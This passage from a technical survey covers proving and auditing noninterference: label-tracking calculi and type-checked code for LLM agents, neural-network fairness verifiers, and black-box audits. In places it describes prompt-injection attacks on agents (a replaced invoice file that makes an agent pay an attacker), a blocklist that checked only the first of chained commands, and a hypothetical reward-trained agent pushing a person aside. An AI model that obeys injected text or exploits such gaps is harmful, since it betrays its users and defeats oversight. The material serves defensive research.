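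- Prompt sends a value to the model, adds the prompt and the reply to the conversation, and converts the reply into a value the program can use, which may itself be code.
- Fork runs part of the program on a copy of the conversation, then restores the original.
- Clear empties the conversation.

A program can use fork and clear to build a quarantined model like Willison's. Inside a fork, it clears the conversation and asks the model to extract an address from an email. When the fork ends, the program has the address with an untrusted label, and the main conversation has never contained the email.

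Conversations can leak information in the same way as Fenton's program. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program prompts the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then sends a second prompt to set x to true. Last, it prompts the model for the value of x. When the secret is false, the program skips the second prompt, so a simple label tracker would leave the conversation public even though x reveals the secret. The calculus prevents this by stopping any program that would add to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret.

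The stop itself reveals that the secret was true, so the main theorem is termination-insensitive, meaning that it compares only runs that finish. Write e₀ ∼ₖ e₁ if two programs, including their data, differ only in parts whose labels hide them from an observer at level k. Write e ⇓ C, V if running e ends with conversation C and result V. The theorem is

```
if   e₀ ∼ₖ e₁   and   e₀ ⇓ C₀, V₀   and   e₁ ⇓ C₁, V₁,
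then C₀ ∼ₖ C₁   and   V₀ ∼ₖ V₁.
```

For the email agent, e₀ and e₁ are the same agent given different messages from a stranger, and the observer sees only trusted data. If both runs finish, every part of the result that carries a trusted label is the same in both, including any payment that the policy requires to be trusted. The February version treats the model as a function that always gives the same reply to the same conversation.

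### Why asking about a label can leak

Agents need to check labels, for example before sending money, but the answer to such a check can reveal a secret. Suppose there are three levels (public, confidential and secret) and b is a confidential yes-or-no value:

```
x      := if b then (a confidential value) else (a secret value)
answer := is x labeled confidential or lower?
```

The answer is yes exactly when b is true. If the answer is public, anyone can learn b from it, even though the program never displays b or x. This cannot happen with only two levels, because x would inherit the higher label from b in both cases.

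In February, Garby and colleagues proved their theorem for programs that avoid the problem in one of three ways. A program can make no label checks, use only one label above the lowest, or use safer kinds of check. One kind stops the run if the label is too high. The other labels its answer at least as high as the label named in the check, which is "confidential" in this example, so the public never sees the answer. The later version treats all ordinary label checks this second way.

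### Random replies and a machine-checked proof

The first implementation was about 4,000 lines of Python. The proof covered the calculus but not this code, so a programming mistake could have broken the guarantee. In a later 2026 version, Garby and colleagues wrote the software in Lean, a language that can also check mathematical proofs. The machine-checked theorems apply to the program that runs the agent and calls the model.

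This version also allows random replies, using the weaker form of probabilistic noninterference that ignores unfinished runs. For two different messages from a stranger, let μ₀ and μ₁ give the probability of each output that the observer might see. The proof introduces an imaginary run that skips each step as soon as its label becomes untrusted and puts an empty value in its place. This run cannot depend on the stranger's message, so it has the same output probabilities, ω, in both cases. Skipping steps also removes chances for the run to get stuck, so for every output x,

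μ₀(x) ≤ ω(x) and μ₁(x) ≤ ω(x).

The probabilities in ω add up to at most 1. If the real runs always finish, the probabilities in μ₀ and in μ₁ each add up to 1, so neither can be smaller than ω anywhere, and all three are equal.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in the calculus and tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each three times. Its planner writes code and tries it on artificial data until it works, and only then runs it on the real account. Errors caused by untrusted data therefore can't influence how the planner rewrites its code. CaMeL's retry loop runs outside its label-checking interpreter and lacks this guarantee.

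The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks for the two models that the researchers also tested with CaMeL.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, label checks on | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Randori completed nearly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks on. The comparison somewhat favors Randori, which enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets its planner endorse untrusted data. Without endorsement, Randori's score with MiMo-v2.5 fell to 54.2 percent. The margins of error are also wide, around 20 percentage points either way, because there were only 16 tasks.

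Across three models, Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The planner had endorsed the details in the file, so the agent paid the attacker. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the code written for the user's task would never call the tools the attack needed, so those attacks would generally have failed even without label checks.

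One theorem shows that endorsement cannot cause a secret to leak, no matter how a program endorses untrusted data or what an attacker writes. However, the theorem does not rule out bad payments, which endorsement can still cause.

### Agent code that must pass a type checker

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system that uses an existing programming language, Haskell. In Haskell, a program's type also shows what effects it may have, such as writing to a file. The developer specifies the type that the agent's code must have, and the model writes a program. ELBA runs the program only if it passes the type checker. Otherwise, the model receives the error message and tries again.

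The main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may save only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The developer defines a type called Trusted, and the agent can obtain a trusted entry only through the function that fetches it from DBLP. The function that saves entries accepts only trusted ones. The agent can still sort and filter entries with any code, but a program that saves an invented entry will not pass the type checker. In a test of 100 bibliographies with the model Sonnet 5, ELBA produced no false citations among 925, while an ordinary agent with web search produced 19 among 1,002. The type guarantees where an entry came from, but the agent could still choose an irrelevant paper.

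The agent's code can also call another agent and pass it a result to examine. The new agent's code must satisfy the same restrictions or stricter ones. These calls let an agent choose its next step after reading data, which CaMeL's fixed plans do not allow.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language's type system guarantees for ordinary programs still holds when those programs call agents. Their proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that requests code from the model, checks its type and runs it. The new program behaves the same as the original and contains only ordinary code, so the type system's guarantee applies to it. Their definition of a property covers conditions on whole sets of runs, so the theorem can apply to noninterference. But the theorem adds nothing to the host language's guarantees, so if the type system does not prevent a leak in ordinary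 code, it will not prevent one in an agent's code.

ELBA controls information flow with LIO, an established Haskell library that checks labels while a program runs. The types prevent the agent's code from bypassing those checks. Because the checks happen at run time, a program can pass the type checker and still stop halfway through a task because of a label violation.

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four 2026 models. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Without policies, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL.

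None of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against either system, even with policies off, so these tests could not show whether the policies improved security. The researchers therefore simulated a model that always obeys injected instructions, which is a better test of a guarantee that is supposed to hold however the model behaves. They did this by giving a sub-agent the attacker's text as its whole task. Without policies, 16 to 42 percent of these attacks succeeded, but none did with policies on, once the researchers discounted 29 runs that AgentDojo wrongly counted as successes.

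### What the proofs assume

Every route from the agent to the outside world must pass through a checked operation, which is called complete mediation. Many languages have features that would let code bypass these operations. ELBA can restrict agents to Safe Haskell, which leaves out functions that hide a program's effects. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a similar safe mode for Scala, where code needs an object called a capability to use a file or a network connection. The compiler tracks capabilities through their types, so safe mode bans features that would let code disguise a type. In *LACUNA* (2026), which also uses Scala, an agent may read a file while it holds the capability for input and output. If the agent returns a function that will read files later, the function's type shows that it contains the capability, so the compiler can stop the function from leaving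 the permitted part of the program.

Checks based on the text of a command are easier to evade. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a command joined several instructions, the software checked only the first against its list of forbidden commands.

A proof also depends on an accurate model of the agent's surroundings. Garby and colleagues assume that all data sources are inside the program, and Randori's bank is a simulation written in the calculus. A real agent's stored data could lose its label between requests, which SPA guards against, but the model used in the proof doesn't include this possibility.

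Most of these proofs do not cover running time or whether a program finishes. Suppose a program displays 0, 1, 2 and so on, and enters an endless loop when it reaches a secret number. Many analysis tools accept it, yet anyone watching the screen learns the secret from the last number displayed. Ruling out leaks through running time requires a separate proof. *Decomposition Instead of Self-composition for Proving the Absence of Timing Channels* (Antonopoulos, Gazzillo and colleagues, 2017) does this by dividing a program's possible runs into groups and analyzing the running time of each.

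The labels must also be correct, and a proof cannot check this. Consider an agent's program for paying an invoice:

```
invoice := read_file("invoice.txt")
account := extract_account(invoice)
stop unless account is trusted
send_money(account, 900)
```

If read_file labels its results as untrusted, the program always stops at the third line. The developer might instead label them as trusted, assuming that the files belong to the user. If the folder also receives email attachments, a stranger can then send a false invoice and collect the money.

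The noninterference theorem is still true, but the wrong label has moved the invoice from the barred input g to the other inputs u. The theorem no longer compares runs with different invoices, so it holds even if the invoice determines who gets paid. Running the proof again would give the same result. To find the mistake, someone has to ask who can put files in the folder.

The label-tracking software can introduce the same error. Garby and colleagues found that when CaMeL inserted an untrusted value into text, it labeled the result as trusted. Their theorems rule out this kind of fault in their own interpreter, but not a wrong label from a developer.

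Teuber and Beckert worry that software companies will use such proofs as a seal of approval without understanding or disclosing the assumptions behind them. They recommend publishing every assumption and limitation along with the result. For the wage tax, this would mean stating which of the 35 inputs the analysts barred, which outputs they protected and which years' programs they checked. A reader could then notice, for example, if the analysts had not barred another input that also recorded the employee's religion.

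## Training and verifying a model that must ignore an input

A neural network is also a program, but nobody writes its rules. It performs simple arithmetic using constants called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on past examples. If age helps predict who repaid past loans, training will probably produce a network that uses age, even if no programmer intended it. A lender who wants the network to ignore age can examine what the training rewards, change the training, or try to prove that the finished network satisfies noninterference.

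### What the training rewards

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyze training with a causal influence diagram. This is a causal graph with a node for the model's decision and a node for the score that training tries to maximize. An arrow into the decision means that the model can see that variable. In their example, a university trains a model to predict new students' grades:

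```
race                   → high school
high school            → education
education              → grade
high school, gender    → predicted grade   (the decision)
grade, predicted grade → accuracy          (the score)
```

The model sees each applicant's high school and gender, but not their race. The example assumes that gender has no effect on grades.

A variable has a response incentive if every optimal way of making the decision responds to it, meaning that changing the variable would change the decision in at least one case. The diagram shows where such an incentive is possible:

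1. Delete the arrow into the decision from any input that says nothing more about the score once the other inputs are known.
2. Check whether the remaining arrows lead from the variable to the decision.

Gender does not help predict the grade, so its arrow is removed. The high school does, so its arrow stays, leaving a path from race through high school to the predicted grade. Race can therefore have a response incentive, but gender cannot.

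Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on race exists exactly when every optimal model is counterfactually unfair with respect to race. The model in the example never receives an applicant's race, so it satisfies noninterference for race, but training can still reward it for responding to race through the high school. Removing the high school from the inputs would remove the incentive but leave gender as the only input, so the best model would predict the same grade for everyone. If the university later added race as an input, the most accurate model would use it.

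The absence of an incentive does not guarantee noninterference, because a model trained on a few hundred students might still pick up a chance pattern that links gender to grades. The analysis also depends on a correct diagram, and it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. But it lets a designer find a problem such as the route through high school before training the model.

### Removing a path from the reward

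A designer can also change what the training rewards. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for systems that might gain by changing something they should leave alone. For example, a system that recommends articles could get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the system's actions had not affected the protected variable, in this case the users' tastes, so the system gets no reward for changing it.

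In the simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river.

| Plan | Ordinary reward | Reward with the person's position held at "on the path" |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Push the person, then take the short path | 10 | 0 |

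An agent trained on the ordinary reward pushes the person, while one trained on the path-specific reward takes the long path. If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the second agent takes the short path, because it still reads the person's position and responds to it. Noninterference forbids responding to a variable, but this method only removes the reward for changing one, so a path-specific objective of this kind would not stop a lender's model from using age. Everitt and colleagues left a path-specific version of the response incentive to future work.

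Removing the reward does not always protect the variable either. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15 percent to the training time. But preferences still drifted, even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

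### Leaving the input out

Leaving out the barred input guarantees noninterference for a network, as it does for any program, but the network can still use proxies among the remaining inputs. Urban, Christakis and colleagues point out in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) that a credit model can use first name in place of gender. The input also can't be left out if the rule depends on it, as when a lender may consider age only above a certain threshold.

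The owner of a finished network can get the same guarantee without retraining it, by giving the network the same value g₀ for everyone. The new program is

P′(g, u) = P(g₀, u),

and since g does not appear on the right, changing it can't change the decision. The choice of g₀ still matters. If the lender always entered age group 5 into the two-threshold loan program, everyone would need a score of 6. With age group 7, everyone would need an 8. A network may also become less accurate when one of its inputs is fixed.

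### Training on pairs and penalizing differences

Other methods keep the input but train the network to rely on it less. One method is to train on pairs. The trainer copies each record, changes only the barred value, and keeps the correct answer the same. In the enlarged dataset, the barred value doesn't help predict the answer once the other inputs are known, so the response incentive disappears. The resulting network may still depend on the barred value, because training rarely finds a perfect solution and the data covers only some of the possible inputs.

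A penalty works on the quantity that training minimizes. In its general form, this is

```
prediction error + λ × average gap between the scores for (g₁, u) and (g₂, u)
```

where λ sets how much the gap matters. A larger λ usually narrows the gap at some cost in accuracy. However, even a tiny remaining gap can change the decision for an applicant close to the cutoff.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on small networks that already discriminated. The networks predicted income, credit risk, reoffending or whether a bank customer would open a term deposit. The table shows the share of inputs for which changing only the barred attribute changed the prediction, averaged over nine combinations of dataset and attribute. The penalty method is a recent one called GRFT.

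| Method | Records in the datasets | Randomly generated inputs | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 4.8% | |
| Training on pairs | 4.1% | 1.9% | 1.8 points |
| Penalty on differences | 3.0% | 1.3% | 3.3 points |

Both methods reduced the average, but not to zero. On the German credit data, however, training on pairs raised the share of people whose prediction depended on gender from 2.6 to 4.3 percent.

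Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, aim for a guarantee. They start with a network that a verifier has proved fair. Such a network is easy to find because it does not have to be accurate yet, so one that gives everyone the same answer would do. During training, they randomly replace the barred value in some of the records, at a rate meant to keep the weights from moving, on average, in favor of any group. In the simplest case, with two groups and a replacement rate of one half, the recorded group is equally likely to be either one.

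Zhang and Sun tested six-layer networks on six tabular datasets. Changing the barred attribute never changed a prediction on the test data. With ordinary training, changing gender changed the prediction for 74 percent of the law students in one dataset. Training on the census data took 2 percent longer than usual. Accuracy was usually within one percentage point of that of ordinary training, although it fell from 72.5 to 67.8 percent on the reoffending data. They also trained a network with 8.4 million weights, which is far larger than any network the verifiers below have handled.

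Zhang and Sun overstate their result when they describe the trained networks as proven fair. Their theorem says that a network that ignores the barred input before a training step is *expected* to ignore it afterward, and the proof treats each step as very small. Real training takes many steps of ordinary size on random samples, and any of them could introduce a slight dependence. Zhang and Sun verified the starting networks but only tested the finished ones. If a rule only bars the use of one column, leaving that column out gives a stronger guarantee for less work.

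### Searching for a pair of inputs

Proofs about trained networks matter most when the input cannot simply be left out. An auditor may have to judge a network someone else built, or the rule may have exceptions. The rule may also restrict the input's influence in only one direction, as the CFPB's rule on applicants aged 62 or over does.

The usual way to verify noninterference is self-composition, which analyzes two copies of the network together. The verifier gives each input an allowed range and searches those ranges for two cases that differ only in the input the model must ignore but produce different outputs. It may find such a pair, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

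Ma and colleagues give an example network that is small enough to check by hand. Its barred input x₁ can be any number from 0 to 8, and its permitted input x₂ any number from −1 to 1.

```
h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 6x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 6x₂)
y  = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂        (approve if y is at least 0)
```

Here h₁ and h₂ are the network's two hidden units (neurons). A unit is inactive when its value is 0. Suppose x₂ is 0. If x₁ is 4, both units equal 4, y is 0.2, and the network approves. If x₁ is 8, both units equal 8, y is −0.6, and the network refuses, so this one pair of inputs is enough to prove a violation.

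A proof of fairness has to cover the whole range. Suppose instead that x₁ can only be between 0 and 4. Each unit is then at most 4 + 6 = 10, so y is at least 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. This bound is too loose to settle the question, because it assumes that both units reach 10 together. The first reaches 10 only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1. Dividing the range of x₂ into pieces solves the problem:

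| Range of x₂ | Largest h₁ | Largest h₂ | y is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 5.5 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 8.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Negative values of x₂ give the same results with h₁ and h₂ swapped. The network therefore approves everyone in this smaller range, and x₁ cannot change any decision. In the last row h₂ is always inactive, so a verifier could delete it and check a simpler network.

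This shortcut needs only one copy of the network, because everyone in a row gets the same decision. If x₂ changed the decision within a row, the verifier would have to compare two copies with the same x₂.

Larger networks are difficult to verify because each hidden unit can be active or inactive, so n units can produce up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is more than 10⁹⁵ for 318 units. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verifying neural networks is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Comparing two runs does not put the problem in a harder class. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that a verifier can reduce counterfactual fairness for a fixed network to an ordinary question about the range of its outputs by adding a few extra units. The same holds for monotonicity, the requirement that a score never fall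 when a given input rises. The same solvers could therefore check one-sided rules like the one on age.

### Verification tools and their limits

Urban and colleagues built an early verifier called Libra. It divides up the permitted inputs, identifies units that are always active or always inactive in each region, and then works backward from the outputs to find which inputs lead to each decision. It can also give a partial answer. On an invented credit network with four hidden units, it proved that age made no difference to decisions in the lower half of the range of loan amounts, found that age did matter for some larger amounts, and left the top quarter unanalyzed.

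The table shows what share of the possible inputs Libra could analyze within 13 hours for networks trained on US census data. The narrow group consists of single white people aged up to 53 in private-sector, blue-collar jobs, who make up 0.009 percent of the possible inputs.

| Hidden units | All inputs | Narrow group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% in 1 h 29 min | 100% in 3 min |
| 80 | 61.4% in 10 h 25 min | 99.96% in 3 min |
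| 320 | 24.3% in 9 h 42 min | 99.94% in 4 min |
| 1,280 | no result in 13 h | 99.95% in 25 min |

Urban and colleagues conclude that the size of the input region matters more than the size of the network. But for a rule that protects everyone, the relevant results are those in the column for all inputs.

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, tested 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, trained on bank marketing, credit and income data. They first gave the two-copy problem directly to a general-purpose solver, which settled one network within its 30-hour limit. Their own tool, Fairify, divides the inputs into as many as 16,000 regions and removes the neurons that are inactive in each. It found violations in 19 networks within 30 minutes each, and in three more when they allowed an hour and used smaller regions. The last three remained undecided, so Fairify certified none of the 25 networks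 as fair for all inputs.

It did certify some networks for some regions of inputs. For a bank-marketing network with 35 neurons, it settled all 510 regions, proving 354 fair and finding violations in the other 156. For an income network with 145 neurons, it settled only 7 of 16,000 regions in half an hour.

Some violations involve unlikely people. In one network, Fairify found two 89-year-olds, each working 59 hours a week, who differed only in race but received different predictions. That breaks the strict rule, but a lender may reasonably ask whether anyone like them will ever apply. Biswas and Rajan let users limit the search to a chosen group, such as people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. They took the allowed input ranges from the training data, so a certificate does not cover applicants outside those ranges.

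They also checked a stricter rule, under which two people from different groups must get the same decision even if one permitted input differs slightly. Suppose the rule allows a difference of one working hour a week. A woman who works 40 hours must then get the same decision as a man who works 41, who must get the same decision as a woman who works 42, and so on. A network that satisfies the rule for every input therefore can't use working hours at all, which makes this certificate unsuitable for a lender who wants hours to count.

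The rule could also be changed to account for how confident the network is. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) adds confidence to checks that compare two runs. Such a rule could require equal decisions only where the network is confident, which would exclude tiny differences near the cutoff. But it would also leave applicants near the cutoff unprotected, and a small influence is most likely to change the decision for them.

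More recent tools improve on these results but do not remove the basic difficulty. *FairQuant* (2024) reports outperforming Fairify, and it measures how much of the input space a network treats fairly, which is useful when a complete proof fails. PyFair, the tool in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), joins two copies of the network and explores their possible paths. The search is a proof only if it covers every path; otherwise it is a thorough test. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) takes a standard method that divides hard problems into easier cases and adapts it to properties that compare several runs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads the work over several processors.

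General-purpose verifiers have improved quickly too. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* describes α,β-CROWN as the state of the art. This verifier calculates provable bounds on each neuron, which are a more refined version of those worked out by hand above. But researchers have most often studied local robustness, which requires the same answer for all inputs close to one example, whereas noninterference has to hold around every possible example.

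### Using the bounds to repair a network

Ma and colleagues' own method, ProF, uses bounds of this kind to change the network. In the example with two hidden units, if x₁ again ranges from 0 to 8, each unit is at most 14. If ProF shrinks the weight on each unit from 0.1 to 1/28, or about 0.036, y can't fall below 1 − 14/28 − 14/28 = 0. The network then approves everyone in the range, so x₁ no longer affects the decision.

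This changes the network more than necessary. The two units together never exceed 16, so a weight of 1/16, or about 0.063, would have been enough. ProF's full version therefore also records how each unit depends on the inputs, which gives tighter bounds and smaller changes.

ProF repaired each network using 100 training records. Afterward, changing the barred attribute could not change the prediction for any of those records. In the full datasets, 0.4 percent of predictions still depended on it, compared with 3.0 percent for the penalty method. ProF took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Its guarantee covers only the 100 records and anyone whose permitted inputs match one of theirs, so most of the repaired networks still violate noninterference for some other inputs.

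### Why these proofs do not reach language models

The fairness verifiers above work on tables, where each person has a fixed list of attributes and the barred attribute is in a known column. The networks they check have at most a few thousand neurons and usually consist of simple units like those in the example. Large language models have billions of weights, use more complicated operations, and read text of varying length.

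The number of possible inputs is also far greater. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens. For the email agent, at least, the barred input is clear, because it is the stranger's whole message. These methods cannot prove that a language model will choose the same action for every such message, but the designer can keep the message away from the planner, as FIDES and CaMeL do.

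A rule against using gender to judge a CV raises a further problem, because nobody can say exactly what g and u are. Suppose a CV mentions a woman's name, a girls' school, a year of maternity leave and the captaincy of a women's football team. Changing only the name leaves the other clues in place and produces an odd document. Changing all of them also alters the applicant's education and experience, which the employer may be allowed to consider. Many reasonable versions of "the same CV with another gender" exist, and they may lead to different decisions. A proof would need an agreed list of changes and would cover only those.

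An employer could have a language model fill in a fixed form from each CV, with fields such as years of experience, and let a small network decide from the form. A verifier might then prove something about the small network, but the proof would not cover the language model, which might credit a man with more relevant experience than a woman who had done the same work.

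## Auditing a deployed model by changing its inputs

An auditor can test a system that nobody has managed to verify by submitting two cases that differ only in the barred input and comparing the decisions. This requires no access to the code or the weights, so a researcher can test a company's website this way, and an employer can test a language model supplied by someone else.

### The procedure

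Suppose an employer uses a language model to decide which applicants to interview, and the rule says that an applicant's name must make no difference. An audit has these steps:

1. Name the decision and the barred input.
2. Draw cases at random from the population the audit should cover, such as last year's résumés.
3. Make two copies of each case and change only the name.
4. Randomize anything else that might differ between the copies, such as which name from a list each one receives and which copy the model reads first.
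5. Run both copies with the same model, prompt and settings. If the outputs are random, also rerun some unchanged copies to see how often the decision changes by itself.
6. Count the pairs with different decisions, separately for each direction, and apply a statistical test chosen before seeing the results.
7. Report every comparison, including those that found nothing, with the exact configuration and the smallest effect the audit could have detected.

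### Experiments on a system that nobody can reset

The employer can run both copies from the same starting point, but someone studying Google's advertising can't, because each visit may change what Google has stored and advertisers change their bids between visits.

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, proved that no analysis based only on inputs and outputs can be certain that it has found interference. Suppose an auditor makes two different visits, sees different ads, and reports interference. The system might have shown those ads in that order whatever the visitor did, in which case it satisfies noninterference. A similar argument shows that the auditor can't be certain that interference is absent either.

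An auditor can still gather statistical evidence of interference. Tschantz and colleagues also proved that a system violates probabilistic noninterference exactly when the barred input can have a causal effect on the output while the other inputs stay fixed. Detecting interference from outside the system is therefore a problem of causal inference, and the auditor can use the methods of a drug trial. A researcher can't both give a mouse a drug and withhold it from the same mouse, so they give it to a random half of a large group. If the treated mice then die much more often than the others, the drug is a far more likely explanation than an unlucky split.

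A permutation test calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the input made no difference. Suppose an auditor creates eight simulated users, sets a random four to male and the others to female, and finds that all the male users and none of the female ones see a certain ad. If gender made no difference, every other assignment of the labels would have been equally likely to occur with these results. There are 70 ways to choose four users out of eight, and only one puts the male label on exactly the four who saw the ad, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 1.4 percent.

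Advertisers' bids are another problem because they are inputs to Google that the auditor can't see or hold fixed. Tschantz and colleagues therefore treat Google and its advertisers as a single system, which makes the bids internal to it, but the experiment then can't show which of the companies caused the effect.

### Google's job advertisements

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, built a tool called AdFisher to run such experiments. In May 2014, it created 1,000 simulated users and used Google's Ad Settings page to set the gender of half to female and half to male. All of them visited 100 employment websites, and AdFisher recorded the ads Google showed them on the *Times of India* website. The users ran in batches of ten, and the test compared only users in the same batch because the supply of ads changes over time.

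The researchers trained a statistical model to predict a user's gender from the ads shown to 900 of the users, without deciding beforehand which ads to look for. The model then predicted the gender of the remaining 100 with 93 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The p-value was below 0.00005 after a correction for the number of experiments. Two ads for a coaching service for "$200k+" executive jobs were the best clues that a user was male. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

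In a July repeat, the model's accuracy was 55 percent, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). By then the coaching ads had almost disappeared. Google showed them only 48 times, always to male users, and Datta, Tschantz and Datta think a longer experiment might have found a significant difference. The July result doesn't show that gender had stopped mattering. The May result is strong evidence of interference at that time, but the researchers could not tell whether Google or an advertiser was responsible.

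### What a result can prove

One pair with different decisions proves a violation if the system is deterministic and the auditor controls its other inputs. A clean result is weaker. Let r be the share of all possible pairs, in the population the auditor sampled, that have different decisions. The chance of drawing n random pairs and finding no difference is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 3,000 pairs,

```
(1 − r)^3000 = 0.05   when   r = 0.000998
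```

An auditor who finds no changed decisions in 3,000 random pairs can say with 95 percent confidence that r, the share of all pairs in which the decision changes, is below about 0.1 percent. If r were higher than that, the chance of finding no changes would have been less than 5 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives nearly the same limit. For a deterministic yes-or-no program and two groups, r is the fairness spread, so the limit applies to that measure too.

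An audit of random pairs doesn't put an upper limit on worst-case influence. For example, it could miss the earlier case of the lender that refuses older applicants with a score of exactly 10. If one applicant in 1,000 has that score, an audit of 3,000 random pairs will miss the violation about 5 percent of the time. If only one in 10,000 has it, the audit will miss it 74 percent of the time. Ruling out such cases requires a proof that covers all inputs.

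The limit also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. If an email agent behaves identically on 3,000 pairs of ordinary messages, the auditor has learned almost nothing about how it would respond to a message that an attacker writes to control it. Testers have to search for such messages deliberately, and a search that finds none does not establish a comparable percentage limit.

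### When the decision changes by itself

If a model samples its output, one changed decision does not prove a violation. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a medical agent's decisions change by chance, a rate they call the instability floor. They ran the agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases, without changing anything. The agent made several decisions about each patient, and a given decision differed in 8.7 percent of comparisons between two runs. The rate was 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent.

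It is tempting to clear a system if swapping the barred input changes decisions no more often than an unchanged rerun does. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this can fail. Suppose a program approves a case with probability p₀ under one name and p₁ under another. The expected share of pairs with different decisions is

```
p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀)  =  average of the two floors + (p₁ − p₀)²
```

where the floor for a name with approval probability p is 2p(1 − p). Squaring makes a moderate effect almost invisible. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the name adds only 0.01 to the average floor.

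Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 cases with these probabilities. About 500 pairs will have different decisions. Rerunning the cases under the first name alone would also produce about 500 changes, so the total gives no sign that the name matters. The direction of the changes does, because about 300 favor the second name and 200 favor the first. McNemar's test uses this difference. If b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction, its statistic is

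```
(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (100 − 1)² / 500 = 19.6
```

If the name made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time, so 19.6 is strong evidence of an effect. The test needs only one run per copy, but it can miss effects that cancel out, as with the lender that favors one gender for small loans and the other for large ones. To find these, the auditor has to run individual cases many times under each name or analyze different kinds of case separately.

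Setting a model's temperature to 0, so that it chooses the most probable token every time, doesn't always make its answers consistent. This setting removed all disagreement between repeated runs in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran locally, but not in a model they reached through an outside service. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39 percent of the disagreement in their main model. An auditor should therefore measure the disagreement between repeated runs in the configuration the organization actually uses.

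### Quantitative input influence

An auditor may also want to know which inputs are responsible for a group's low acceptance rate. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, measure this by replacing one input with a random value. Let Q be the quantity of interest, such as the share of women a company hires. The influence of input i is

```
influence of i = Q(real inputs) − Q(inputs with i redrawn at random)
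```

The new values of input i come from the whole population, independently of everything else about each person. Because i is then no longer correlated with the other inputs, any change in Q comes from the program's use of i.

The main example is a moving company that considers applicants' gender and ability to lift heavy weights. Suppose five women and five men apply, and one of the women and four of the men can lift the weights. One program hires everyone who can lift them. A second program hires those people and all the men.

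| Program | Women hired | After redrawing gender | After redrawing lifting ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting ability only | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Lifting ability, or male | 20% | 60% | 50% |

Under the second program, the woman who can lift the weights is hired regardless of her recorded gender. The other four women are hired whenever the random draw records them as men, which happens half the time. This raises the women's hiring rate from 20% to 60% on average. Gender's influence on women's hiring is therefore 20 − 60 = −40 percentage points under this program and 0 under the first. Both programs actually hire the same share of women, so an auditor who looked only at that rate could not tell them apart.

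A group's average can still miss influence on individuals. For the lender that treats the genders in opposite ways at each loan amount, redrawing gender leaves women's acceptance rate at 50 percent, so this measure is 0. Datta, Sen and Zick also define a version for individuals, the probability that redrawing the input changes a person's decision. For this lender, this is 50 percent for everyone. If the two groups are equally common and the program is deterministic, the average of this probability is half the fairness spread, because half the random draws leave the group unchanged.

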